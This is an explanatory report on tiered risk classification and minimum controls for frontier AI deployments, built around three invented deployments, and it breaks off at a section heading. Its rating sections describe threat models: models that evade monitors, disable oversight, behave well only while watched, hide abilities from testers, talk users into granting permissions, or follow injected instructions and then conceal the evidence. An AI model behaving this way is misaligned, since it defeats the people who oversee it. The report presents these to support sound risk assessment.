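# Tiered Risk Classification and Minimum Controls for Frontier AI Deployments

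## What is being classified, and what the classification decides

A tiered risk classification for frontier AI is a procedure for deciding how much protection a highly capable AI system needs in a particular use. A developer or regulator rates the system on several kinds of severe harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and uses the ratings to place it in a risk class. Higher classes require stronger measures. Some schemes also require a fixed set of controls for every system in scope, even those with only low ratings. AI companies have published the best-known versions since 2023, and a European Union code of practice and a California statute now refer to such tiers.

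*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as foundation models (models trained on broad data, which developers can adapt to many tasks) that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. The definition includes models that only *could* be dangerous because nobody can reliably predict which new model will be. It excludes narrow tools, such as a program that only searches for toxic molecules. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that the wording was too loose for a statute and suggested computing power as a first proxy. Lawmakers then used that proxy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, and that a US executive order set a reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>.

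A compute threshold can settle which models come into scope. It cannot settle what a given use of one of those models requires.

### Why the deployment is the unit

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model from the system around it. For example, ChatGPT is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A *deployment* is broader still and covers a model together with its tools, permissions, users, safeguards and setting. It includes use inside the developer's own organisation, which some definitions omit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), for example, ties deployment decisions to releasing a system.

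Anthropic's Claude models clearly show why a classification should consider the deployment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations with identical weights, the numerical parameters a model learns in training. Fable 5.1 is open to general users, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. The previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, also shared one underlying model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passed certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. A classification based on weights alone would give both products in each pair the same result.

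Permissions matter as much as filters. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal for an early-warning system, gives a hypothetical frontier model used as an internal research agent an autonomy rating of 0.70, with an interval from 0.55 to 0.85, on a scale where 1 marks the frontier of the sector. Broad tool access, persistent memory and long-running tasks raise the rating, but it stays below 1 because the agent is not permitted to deploy code autonomously. Granting that permission should raise the rating, even though the model's weights would stay the same.

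The protections a developer can rely on depend on the setting in which a model is used. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, the company relies on monitoring and on sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach. Once employees or customers use the model for practical work, safety depends more on its trained behaviour and the controls in the surrounding system. Organisations that buy a model can also classify their uses of it. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) proposes that public institutions sort each use case by type of risk, sensitivity of the sector and reversibility of error, so the same model could be subject to different rules in tax administration and in a courtroom.

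There are also good reasons to assess the model itself. One model may be used in hundreds of products, and no assessor can repeat a full set of weapons-related tests for each. Some protections also have to apply to the model, because a thief who copies the weights gets them without the filters or user checks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found measures for securing weights in eleven. The practical approach is to test capability at the level of the model and use the result in assessing every deployment, where the assessor also takes account of tools, permissions, users and safeguards.

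### Three invented deployments

P is a public chat assistant. Anyone can open an account. P answers in text and has no tools, so it cannot browse, run code or act on another system.

Q is a coding agent, a model that uses software to carry out multi-step tasks. The developer's staff use it inside the company, and its permissions let it change the infrastructure on which the developer trains and runs its models.

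R is a model with strong cyber abilities that the developer offers to vetted defenders. They use it to find security flaws in systems they have authority to examine, and to test how an attacker might exploit those flaws.

P, Q and R could all run on the same model, with looser cyber safeguards for R, but their risks differ. P serves a large, unknown public. Q has a few trusted users but can do damage through its own actions. R's users are also trusted, but its capability is hazardous in anyone else's hands. Classifying deployments only by the number of users, or by whether the product is public, would make Q look like the safest of the three.

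Q and R closely resemble real deployments. OpenAI reports that it monitors all internal deployments that use tools, which would include Q. It widened its monitoring after a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded from the incident that sandboxing alone could not contain its most capable models. The closest match to R is a model that OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as trained to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported in November 2026 that a small group of vetted customers would get the model first.

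### From ratings to measures

Classification starts from a list of *threat dimensions*, which are kinds of severe harm that the assessor rates separately. Examples include biological misuse and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. METR found that company policies most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and that only some cover persuasion, self-replication or deception of the developer.

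A *risk profile* lists the ratings separately. Anthropic's findings on Mythos 5.1 are effectively a risk profile. The company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but not that it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It rated the risk from automated AI research as low, and raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". One test of harmful manipulation was inconclusive. A *single score* would combine these findings into one number or level, for instance by averaging.

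Each rating can refer to *inherent risk*, the risk before counting safeguards, or to *residual risk*, the risk that remains after counting them. Suppose P's model can explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen, and a filter stops nearly all such answers. The model's inherent biological risk is then high, but its residual risk may be low. A scheme has to state which risk determines the tier. If the tier depends on residual risk, a good filter can move a deployment into a lower tier that no longer requires the filter.

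A *tier* is a risk class with a defined set of required measures, and a *cut-off* is the rating or measured value at which a deployment moves into the next tier. A cut-off can be described in words, like Anthropic's line between helping a novice with a known weapon and replacing rare experts, or set as a benchmark score. The assessor also needs a rule for combining ratings across dimensions. Under the *highest-rating rule*, which information-security practitioners call the "high-water mark", the highest rating on any dimension determines the tier, so a deployment rated low for biology, low for manipulation and high for cyber goes in the high tier.

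*Universal minimum controls* ("the minimum" for short) apply to every deployment in scope, whatever its tier. A log of what the system did is a typical candidate. *Tier-specific measures* are added according to the tier a deployment reaches. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts agents that organisations build for their own use, attaches audit logs to its standard tier, a kill switch to the enhanced tier and third-party validation to the rigorous tier. A tier can also determine who must approve a launch, or whether the launch happens at all. Anderljung and colleagues wanted assessed risk to determine where a deployment falls between unrestricted release and no release.

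Before launch, someone has to check that the measures are enough. Company frameworks, as Bengio and colleagues describe them, commonly require either an analysis of residual risk or a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular deployment is acceptably safe. For Q, the argument might be that the agent cannot alter a production system without leaving a record, that a person can reverse any change it makes, and that tests support both claims. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls the methods for building safety cases nascent and finds little guidance on how to use the results of a risk analysis in them.

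The assessor must be ready to reclassify a deployment after launch. New techniques can make an old model more capable, which is why Anderljung and colleagues asked developers to repeat the assessment when significant information emerges. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* goes further and proposes setting triggers in advance, so that certain incidents or signs of misuse would automatically lead to tighter access or suspension. If P gains web browsing, it is a different deployment and needs a new rating.

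Skipping that step can cause *misclassification*, the placing of a deployment in a lower or higher tier than its true risk warrants. If Q is placed too low, an agent that can rewrite the developer's infrastructure runs under controls meant for a harmless one. Placing R too high may deprive defenders of a tool and leave the flaws it would have found unfixed.

### Where the tiers came from

METR proposed frontier safety policies in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. The core of such a policy is an if-then commitment: if tests show that a model has reached a stated capability, then the developer must have stated safeguards in place.

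The practice spread at the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the voluntary pledges in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). More companies joined later. The signatories each promised to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. They also promised not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported. Twenty-seven nations also agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

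Companies did not adopt shared thresholds. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published company policies, nine of which included capability thresholds. Bengio and colleagues compare the twelve in a table of risks, tiers and safeguards. The following eight, taken from that table, show how the policies vary.

| Developer | Tiers | Listed at the bottom of the scale | Listed at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
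| OpenAI | High, Critical | Security controls and safeguards from High upwards; nothing below | Halt development until safeguards meet the Critical standard |
| Anthropic | AI Safety Levels 1 to 4+ | No measures at level 1; deployment and security standards from level 2 | Level 4 and above not yet defined |
| Meta | Moderate, High, Critical | Release with appropriate mitigations | Stop development |
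| Microsoft | Low, Medium, High, Critical | Deploy under the company's general responsible-AI requirements | Further review and mitigations |
| NVIDIA | Model-risk scores 1 to 5 | Engineering teams document evaluation results | Detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee |
| Cohere | Low, Medium, High, Very high | Controls for all systems and processes | Additional mitigations fitted to the system and its use |
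| Naver | Low risk, Risk identified, High risk | Deploy and monitor | Do not deploy |
| G42 | Levels 1 to 4 | Basic safeguards | Maximum safety and security measures |

The consequences of a "High" rating depend on the developer. OpenAI may release the model once strong safeguards are in place, Meta does not release it, and Microsoft reviews it further. The other four companies (Google DeepMind, Amazon, Magic and xAI) define critical capabilities or thresholds instead of a scale of named levels, and Magic and xAI rely heavily on benchmark scores.

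Most of these policies classify the model first. Cohere and NVIDIA move partly towards classifying deployments. Cohere considers the use case, and NVIDIA's risk categories depend on intended use and autonomy as well as capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* also argues that capability and compute thresholds set out what developers should do as capability rises but hardly address who downstream may obtain it, which is the central question for R.

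The table is also a snapshot of documents that keep changing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework. Anthropic's September system card rates chemical and biological capability against thresholds that the table's entry for Anthropic does not include.

### Two choices that are easy to confuse

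A designer has to decide whether to keep a separate rating for each risk, called a risk profile, or merge the ratings into a single score. A deployment rated 1 for biology, 1 for manipulation and 4 for cyber has the same average, 2, as one rated 2 on all three. A scheme that keeps only the average treats them alike, although the first has a serious cyber problem. The highest-rating rule scores them 4 and 2.

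That rule also yields one number, so schemes are better distinguished by whether they keep the separate ratings and use them to choose measures than by how many labels they produce. A developer that knows the 4 came from the cyber rating can apply cyber safeguards, but one that has only the final 4 must guess which safeguards it needs or apply them all. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice leans towards profiles, since it calls for signatories to define tiers for each systemic risk they identify. California's Senate Bill 53 is looser. It requires large developers to describe their thresholds, which may have several tiers.

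Whether to set minimum controls is a separate decision from whether to use a single score or a profile. A developer that averages everything into one score can still require logs and incident reports for every deployment. NVIDIA's policy comes close to this, with one five-step scale and documented evaluation results even at the lowest step. A developer with a careful profile can require nothing of deployments that rate low throughout. OpenAI's entry in the table follows this pattern, with separate ratings for each category and no measures listed below High.

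The lowest tier can serve as a minimum only if every higher tier repeats its controls. The difference between minimum and tier-specific controls matters most when a deployment is placed in the wrong tier. Such a deployment may get the wrong tier-specific controls, but the minimum still covers it because the minimum applies as soon as a deployment is in scope.

Advocates of profiles often want a minimum as well. Comparing a profile plus a minimum with a single score alone changes two things at once, so any reduction in harm may be due to the minimum, which a single-score scheme could also adopt.

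## Rating a deployment on each threat dimension

A harm missing from the list of threat dimensions gets no rating or cut-off, so it never triggers a tier-specific measure.

### Which harms get a rating

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains how large developers choose which risks to cover. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The paper lists four features that bring a risk into scope. The model must add danger beyond what existing tools, such as search engines, allow. The harm must be severe and large in scale. There must be a credible pathway to the harm, even if it is unlikely. Finally, the harm could arrive so quickly, or be so hard to reverse, that a developer might have no time to react.

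The Frontier Model Forum found a consensus forming around three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and autonomous behaviour, which includes systems that act against human intentions or rapidly improve themselves. Every member's framework covers at least two of the three. Ratings for autonomous behaviour are based on weaker evidence because, unlike weapons and cyberattacks, it has no history for assessors to study.

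Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, applies almost the same four tests, but its credibility test is stricter because Meta must be able to define a threat scenario that it can simulate. This gives testers something concrete to work on, but excludes any harm that nobody yet knows how to simulate. Meta currently rates chemical and biological risk, cybersecurity and loss of control, but not manipulation. It accepts that some catastrophic harms unfold gradually or are partly reversible, and deals with those outside the framework.

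Andrew Maynard, who studies risk and innovation, thinks choices like these leave no one responsible for important risks. His *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, published by Future of Being Human, compares safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta released between 2023 and 2026. He concludes that four filters determine which risks stay on the list when a company writes its own: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. He calls the gap between a company's list and the regulators' list the "safety differential".

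Maynard's main example is persuasion. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, graded persuasion from low to critical, alongside cyber, weapons and model autonomy. The April 2025 version dropped it because it did not fit a framework for preventing specified severe harms, and OpenAI left the matter to its usage policies and misuse investigations. The subject returned in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation" in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and EU requirements. Maynard found little evidence that the risk had suddenly grown in between, and the change was instead that regulators were now influencing the list.

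OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks in 2025, which is good evidence that the contents of such a list depend partly on who writes it. The decision may have been right, since investigators may catch influence operations more reliably than a test before launch could predict them. But it also removed the published thresholds for persuasion and the responses OpenAI had committed to in advance. It is better to keep the dimension in the profile and mark its rating as uncertain, because whoever chooses the controls may otherwise mistake a missing rating for a low one.

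### What goes into one rating

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, write a deployment scenario as a list of six things:

*S* = (*M*, *C*, *D*, *T*, *A*, *H*)

*M* is the model, *C* the process that assembles its prompt and context, *D* the data it can reach, *T* its tools, *A* the authority delegated to it, and *H* human oversight and incident response. The risk depends on exposure, the attacker's chance of success, the impact, the maturity of the defences and how well investigators could reconstruct an incident. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang do not specify how these factors combine, so they can be used as a checklist but not to calculate a score.

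Two security researchers apply their method to some familiar cases. They give medium priority to a public chatbot without tools, because it reaches many people but has few effects outside the chat window. They give high priority to both a coding assistant with terminal access and an assistant for penetration testing. Their judgements concern mostly ordinary attacks and aren't based on incident data. Still, their reasoning also applies to severe harms, especially their view that a model's tools and authority often predict risk better than its size.

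Access covers who can use a model and what they can do to it. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a study of AI-enabled terrorism, explained that the developer of a closed-weight model controls every point of access and can combine safety training, filters and user monitoring. He said an open-weight model, which anyone can download, is hard to safeguard. When Meta tests a closed deployment, it assumes an attacker who can send prompts and use the best known jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to defeat a model's refusals. If Meta plans to release the weights or let customers fine-tune the model, it also assumes an attacker who can retrain it.

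The assessor also has to say who might cause the harm. Meta distinguishes small cells with low or moderate skills, who want a known weapon of medium impact, from well-resourced experts seeking a high-impact one. A model might help the first group a lot without helping the second. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe how an outsider can hide instructions in a code comment or an issue report, which a coding agent reads and follows with its user's authority, so outsiders may be able to influence Q even if only staff can use it.

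Loss of control needs no attacker at all. Meta considers it about equally likely in any type of deployment, including internal ones. At Apollo Research, a group that studies this risk, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) propose three factors for assessing it:

- The *deployment context* is the intended use together with the environment in which it takes place. A system that transcribes archive documents for the military has a very different risk profile from one that works in military targeting.
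- *Affordances* are the resources and opportunities that the environment gives the system for affecting the world, such as an internet connection.
- *Permissions* are the authorisations to use those affordances, such as the right to change a file without asking.

Stix and colleagues chose these factors because they found capabilities too poorly understood to guide decisions. Researchers disagree about which capabilities a system would need to escape control, what skills make up each one, and at what level it becomes dangerous. They disagree, for example, about whether a system would need to be able to copy itself. Setting a separate threshold for each capability also misses cases where two moderate capabilities together achieve something that neither could alone.

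The three factors are practical because an organisation can list its tools and permissions today. But they don't measure how likely a model is to misuse that access. On these factors alone, a simple script with administrator rights would get the same rating as a frontier agent with the same rights. Stix and colleagues present their approach as a complement to capability testing, and a rating should use both.

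### Writing levels that raters can apply

An assessor next needs a description of each level. OpenAI treats its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks, and uses a newer document (OpenAI, 2026) to show how its practices fit the law. The newer document covers cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which includes AI self-improvement. It sets tiers for three of these four domains.

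| Tier | Cyber offence | CBRN | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help equivalent to public resources, or material help with known attack methods | Minimal advantage over public information, or minor help to experts | Reliable on complex tasks but below expert level; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
| 2 | Removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Broadly equal to an expert on long, complex tasks; can reliably evade detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
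| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the full production of a biological threat without human help | Better than the top experts on most complex projects; monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion |

The CBRN entry for Tier 2 is the best example to follow when writing such descriptions. OpenAI defines the novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, sets the task as creating a known threat, and measures the model's help against the tools available in 2021. Because the entry specifies an actor, a task and a baseline, a tester can design an experiment in which some novices use the model and others use only the older tools.

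Other entries are harder to apply. Tier 1 for cyber covers everything from help that anyone could find online to material assistance with an active operation, and most security teams would want to separate the two. The loss-of-control scale, most of which OpenAI calls exploratory, combines competence with stealth. A model that works as well as an expert but cannot hide anything meets half of the Tier 2 description, and OpenAI does not explain which tier it belongs in. Raters could also disagree about phrases like "reasonably hardened", though the examples OpenAI adds to each tier should help.

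Harmful manipulation has no tier table. OpenAI argues that monitoring after launch may address this risk better than testing the model beforehand. Monitoring may well provide better evidence, but a rater still needs a definition of a high rating.

Most of these passages describe what a model can do, so they are one input to a deployment's rating. The document also applies mainly to models OpenAI has released externally. It covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that come from circumventing oversight, and Q would at best be one of those cases.

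The same model can receive different ratings under different baselines. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year, from a marginal one, which counts only what a model adds to everything now available. Under a marginal baseline, each new model can look harmless compared with the last one while total risk grows, which the Forum calls "risk creep". A fixed baseline avoids this, but may hold back a careful developer while its rivals release similar models with weaker safeguards. In 2025 the Forum reported that Meta counted other frontier models among existing tools. The second version of Meta's framework uses a world without general-purpose AI as its baseline, which is much closer to a fixed one.

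Meta defines its risk levels by starting with outcomes that it must prevent, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill. For each outcome, it describes threat scenarios, identifies the abilities a model would need to make each one happen, and designs tests for those abilities. A model rates "High" if deploying it could substantially contribute to any one scenario. It rates "Critical" if merely continuing to develop it could do so, or if deployment would uniquely enable a scenario and nothing can mitigate the risk in the proposed setting.

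For loss of control, Meta starts from the human controls that would have to fail first, rather than from a list of possible catastrophes. It picks two controls, the ability to evaluate a system before deployment and the ability to monitor it in operation. It treats an agent that disables its monitor and an agent that behaves well only while watched as separate scenarios, because they require different skills and different defences.

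Starting from outcomes suits a classification of deployments better than starting from capabilities, because a scenario has to include the users, tools and obstacles that a capability description can leave out. Meta's cyber ratings, for example, refer to a particular deployment scenario. However, this method finds only the routes to harm that somebody has imagined. Meta concedes that it cannot anticipate every scenario, and outsiders cannot check for gaps because it does not publish the detailed steps. Broad capability tests are a useful supplement because they may detect a new ability before anyone has worked out how to abuse it.

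### Rating the three deployments

P, Q and R need a common scale. The one below is invented for illustration and uses routes, which are sequences of steps that end in severe harm.

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The deployment adds almost nothing to any credible route |
| 2 | It helps with part of a route, but hard obstacles remain |
| 3 | It removes a main obstacle |
| 4 | It could complete most of a route itself, or give a user nearly everything needed |

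The ratings are inherent, meaning that they take account of the users, tools and permissions, but not of refusals, filters or monitoring. We assume that P and Q run on the developer's general model, and that R runs on a version with extra training in finding software flaws.

| Dimension | P, public chat assistant | Q, internal coding agent | R, cyber model for vetted defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
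| Biological | 2: anyone can ask, and the answers may save a novice some research, but the laboratory work remains | 1: a few known employees use it for infrastructure work | 1: known customers use it for security work, and the extra training adds nothing in biology |
| Cyber | 2: it explains known techniques and drafts code, but cannot run the code or reach a target | 2: planted instructions could misuse its internal access, but it has no special skill in attack | 4: it finds and tests real exploits, so one dishonest customer or stolen login could be enough |
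| Loss of control | 1: it produces only text and cannot act on another system | 4: it can change the systems that train and run the developer's models | 2: it acts through tools and could stray beyond its agreed targets, but customers can stop a job and it cannot alter the developer's systems |
| Manipulation | 3: it talks with a large public and can write tailored persuasion in bulk for anyone | 1: it talks to a few engineers about their work | 1: it has no public audience |

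P is rated 2 for biological risk, 2 for cyber, 1 for loss of control and 3 for manipulation. In the same order, Q is rated 1, 2, 4 and 1, and R is rated 1, 4, 2 and 1.

Q's rating of 4 comes mainly from its permissions and its setting. Stix and colleagues name AI research and development as a high-stakes context, along with the military and critical infrastructure. A malfunction there would do severe damage, and complexity and time pressure make it more likely to spread. Q might also be able to change the software that monitors it. If the developer let Q propose changes but not make them, the rating might fall to 2, even though the model is the same.

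R's rating of 4 reflects the model's capability. Vetting customers makes misuse less likely but doesn't lower the rating, because each customer who passes can use the full capability. P's rating of 3 for manipulation is the most debatable in the table, since it depends on P's reach and on a guess about how persuasive the model is.

### Before and after safeguards

According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often apply one threshold to a model's abilities before safeguards, then a second to the residual risk.

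Meta usually first tests a version of the model without safety mitigations and assigns it a risk level, which determines the mitigations Meta must apply. It then assesses the residual risk, typically by examining how much the protected model could still contribute to a threat scenario. Bengio and colleagues recorded an earlier rule that Meta would not release a model rated High. The second version of Meta's framework permits release if Meta can validate that its safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

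Suppose P's developer switches to a stronger model that can guide a novice through most of the work of making a biological weapon. P's inherent biological rating rises from 2 to 4, but a well-tested filter might bring the residual rating back to 2. Both versions of P then have the same residual rating, but the new one needs much more care because a single filter failure could be catastrophic. The profile should therefore record both the inherent and residual ratings.

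The line between a deployment's design and its safeguards can be unclear. A workable rule is to count a restriction as design if it determines who can use the system or what the system can reach, and as a safeguard if it tries to detect or refuse misuse that remains possible. R's vetting is then part of the design, while a monitor that watches for attacks on unauthorised targets is a safeguard. Other rules are defensible, but the scheme has to specify one in advance. Otherwise, a developer could relabel its filters as design and obtain a lower inherent rating.

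### Rating when the evidence is thin

Nuclear engineers can often calculate a risk from records of how often components fail. Frontier AI has few such records, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that the numbers developers use often come from expert opinion. A rating should therefore include a range and a rule for choosing a value within it.

When the evidence leaves a rating uncertain, the usual rule is to choose the higher one. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. Meta applies similar caution when testing is unfinished. Its cyber assessment begins with simple hacking puzzles that involve finding a hidden text string. If a model has less than a 75% chance of solving them within ten attempts in every category, Meta concludes that it does not exceed the "moderate or lower" level. A model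 that reaches 75% in at least one category is provisionally rated "High" for that deployment, and Meta will not deploy it until harder and more realistic tests are complete.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* uses a hypothetical research agent, Model X, to show how a range can change the result. The proposal multiplies training compute, autonomy and reach to measure how much damage a misaligned model could do. Autonomy and reach are each scored from 0 to 1. Model X used 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, and its autonomy is 0.70, with a range from 0.55 to 0.85. Its reach is 0.15, with a range from 0.10 to 0.25. This is higher than its user base of about 400 researchers would suggest, because the agent also writes to a software pipeline that feeds production systems.

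The central estimates give 3.15 × 10<sup>25</sup>, below the top tier's illustrative cut-off of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The upper ends give 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which puts Model X in the top tier. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* attributes this to the developer, which widened the range for autonomy by disclosing only part of the agent's tool access. Giving stricter ratings to developers that disclose less is sound because it gives them a reason to disclose more.

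The example does not quite show this. With autonomy at its upper end and reach at its central value, the product is 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, below the cut-off. With reach at its upper end and autonomy at its central value, it is 5.25 × 10<sup>25</sup>, above the cut-off. The uncertainty about reach is therefore enough to move Model X up, and full disclosure of its tools might not have brought it back down. Assessors should run this check on real ratings to identify the missing evidence that would change the result.

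*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* also discounts the testing that developers report, according to the testers' independence and their access to the model. Model X's testers logged 1,680 hours:

| Testers | Hours | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
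| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |

The total of 588 is well below the proposed top-tier minimum of 1,000. The paper acknowledges that the weights are placeholders, and hours are a crude measure of quality. But the discount stops a developer from making up for a lack of outside scrutiny with a large internal team.

P's rating for manipulation follows the same approach. There is no accepted test, so a reasonable assessor might put it anywhere from 2 to 3, and the cautious rule makes it 3. But if assessors know so little that the rule pushes most ratings to the top, the developer can no longer tell from the profile where the danger lies. The rule also rewards false confidence, since an assessor who claims a narrow range gives a lower rating than one who admits to a wide range. Recording the range and the reasons for it beside the final rating makes both problems easier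 to spot.

### Where ratings go wrong

Capability tests tend to underestimate what a model can do, because testers try a limited set of prompts and tools for a limited time, and users may later find better methods. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. Meta tries to raise that bound by testing versions trained not to refuse, building software that helps the model use tools, and giving it generous computing budgets. Its testers also read transcripts for failures that an attacker could easily fix.

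Better testing does not help much if the model recognises the test. Meta lists this ability, evaluation awareness, among those that could lead to a loss of control, because a model could adapt its answers to what its developer expects. If a model can hide abilities from its testers, a low score on any dimension, such as biology or cyber, is weak evidence that the ability is absent. If a deployment's loss-of-control rating is high because of deception, the assessor should widen the ranges for the other three dimensions. Q's loss-of-control rating of 4 comes from its permissions, so it would not require wider ranges.

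Dimensions also overlap. Meta files large-scale scams, including long romance and investment frauds, under cybersecurity, but a rater could just as well call them manipulation. If two raters file the same scam differently, one may count it twice and the other may leave it out. A similar question comes up with Q, because Stix and colleagues warn that advanced systems might talk poorly informed users into granting them more permissions. In the ratings above, that possibility counts towards Q's loss of control rather than manipulation. The simplest solution is a written list that assigns each scenario to one dimension.

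Such a list leaves out interactions between dimensions, where a high rating on one makes another worse. R's rating of 2 for loss of control depends on the limits on its targets holding, but R specialises in finding ways through such limits. OpenAI now tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, break through security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. An assessor could require the same test for R before accepting the 2.

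Parts that are safe individually can also interact in harmful ways. In one example from Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, a malicious document distorts an agent's search results and then its summary, triggers a tool call, and finally conceals the evidence in the agent's report. Testing each component separately could miss this sequence, so ratings for agents like Q should include tests of long tasks from start to finish.

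Finally, a developer may credit a safeguard that nobody has shown to work. Meta requires evidence. Its illustrative standard for biological refusals is safe responses to at least 80% of the questions in one test, and to at least 40% when testers use a typical set of attacks, which would let up to 60% of attacks succeed. Meta may set a higher bar where the risk is greater, and an unsafe answer is far from enough to build a weapon. Even so, 40% alone seems too low to justify moving a model from High to Moderate.

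Monitoring needs its own evidence. OpenAI points out that a monitor works better on a model that writes down its intention to cheat than on one that doesn't, so a result from one model may not hold for its successor. If Q's developer replaces the underlying model, it should withdraw the credit for Q's monitor and leave the residual loss-of-control rating at 4 until new tests support a lower one.

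## Combining the ratings into a tier

P, Q and R each have four ratings, but their developers still need a rule for combining those ratings to know which set of measures applies. Depending on the rule, P can rank above Q and R, below them, or level with them on the same twelve ratings.

### The rules applied to P, Q and R

Seven rules cover most published schemes.

- The *sum* adds the four ratings. On a scale from 1 to 4 it runs from 4 to 16.
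- The *weighted average* multiplies each rating by a weight and adds the results. The weights add up to 1, and equal weights give the ordinary average.
- The *product* multiplies the ratings together and runs from 1 to 256.
- The *highest-rating rule* takes the largest of the four.
- The *average with an override* uses the average unless one rating reaches a stated severe level, which sends the deployment straight to the top tier.
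- *Gating* lets one rating, or one fact about the deployment, limit how far the other ratings count.
- The *risk profile* keeps all four ratings, and each one selects the measures for its own dimension.

The table applies them to the three deployments, with the override set at 4. The gate, invented for illustration, caps the result at 2 for any deployment without tools.

| Rule | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
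| Sum | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Average | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Average, loss of control counted double | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Product | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Highest rating | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Average with an override at 4 | 2.0 | Top tier | Top tier |
| Highest rating with a gate for tools | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Profile (biological, cyber, loss of control, manipulation) | 2, 2, 1, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 1 | 1, 4, 2, 1 |

P, Q and R have the same sum and the same ordinary average, although Q and R each have a rating of 4 and P has none. Weights break the tie, but the order depends on which weights the designer chooses. Counting loss of control double puts Q first, while counting manipulation double puts P first, with a weighted average of 2.2 against 1.8 for the other two.

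The product gives the worst result, because it ranks P above both deployments that have a top rating. For a given sum, the product is largest when the ratings are closest to equal. A deployment rated 2 on everything would score 16, twice Q's score, even though it would not remove a main obstacle on any route to severe harm.

An override corrects the average for Q and R but leaves P at 2.0, which hides P's rating of 3 for manipulation. Lowering the override threshold to 3 would put all three deployments in the top tier. The gate also misclassifies P, because although a system usually needs tools to escape control or attack a network by itself, P needs none to write persuasive messages for a large audience. A gate should therefore cover only the dimensions where its condition is necessary.

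The highest-rating rule does better because each of the four dimensions can lead to severe harm on its own. Suppose each step on the scale multiplies the expected harm by ten, so that the ratings stand for 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units. Adding up the harms gives 121 units for P and 1,012 each for Q and R, 1,000 of which come from the top rating.

That result depends on wide gaps between the levels. If each step only doubled the harm, a deployment rated 3 on everything would represent 16 units of harm, and one rated 4, 1, 1 and 1 would represent 11. The highest-rating rule would then put them in the wrong order. A designer who chooses this rule should define levels that are far apart in harm.

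### When multiplying makes sense

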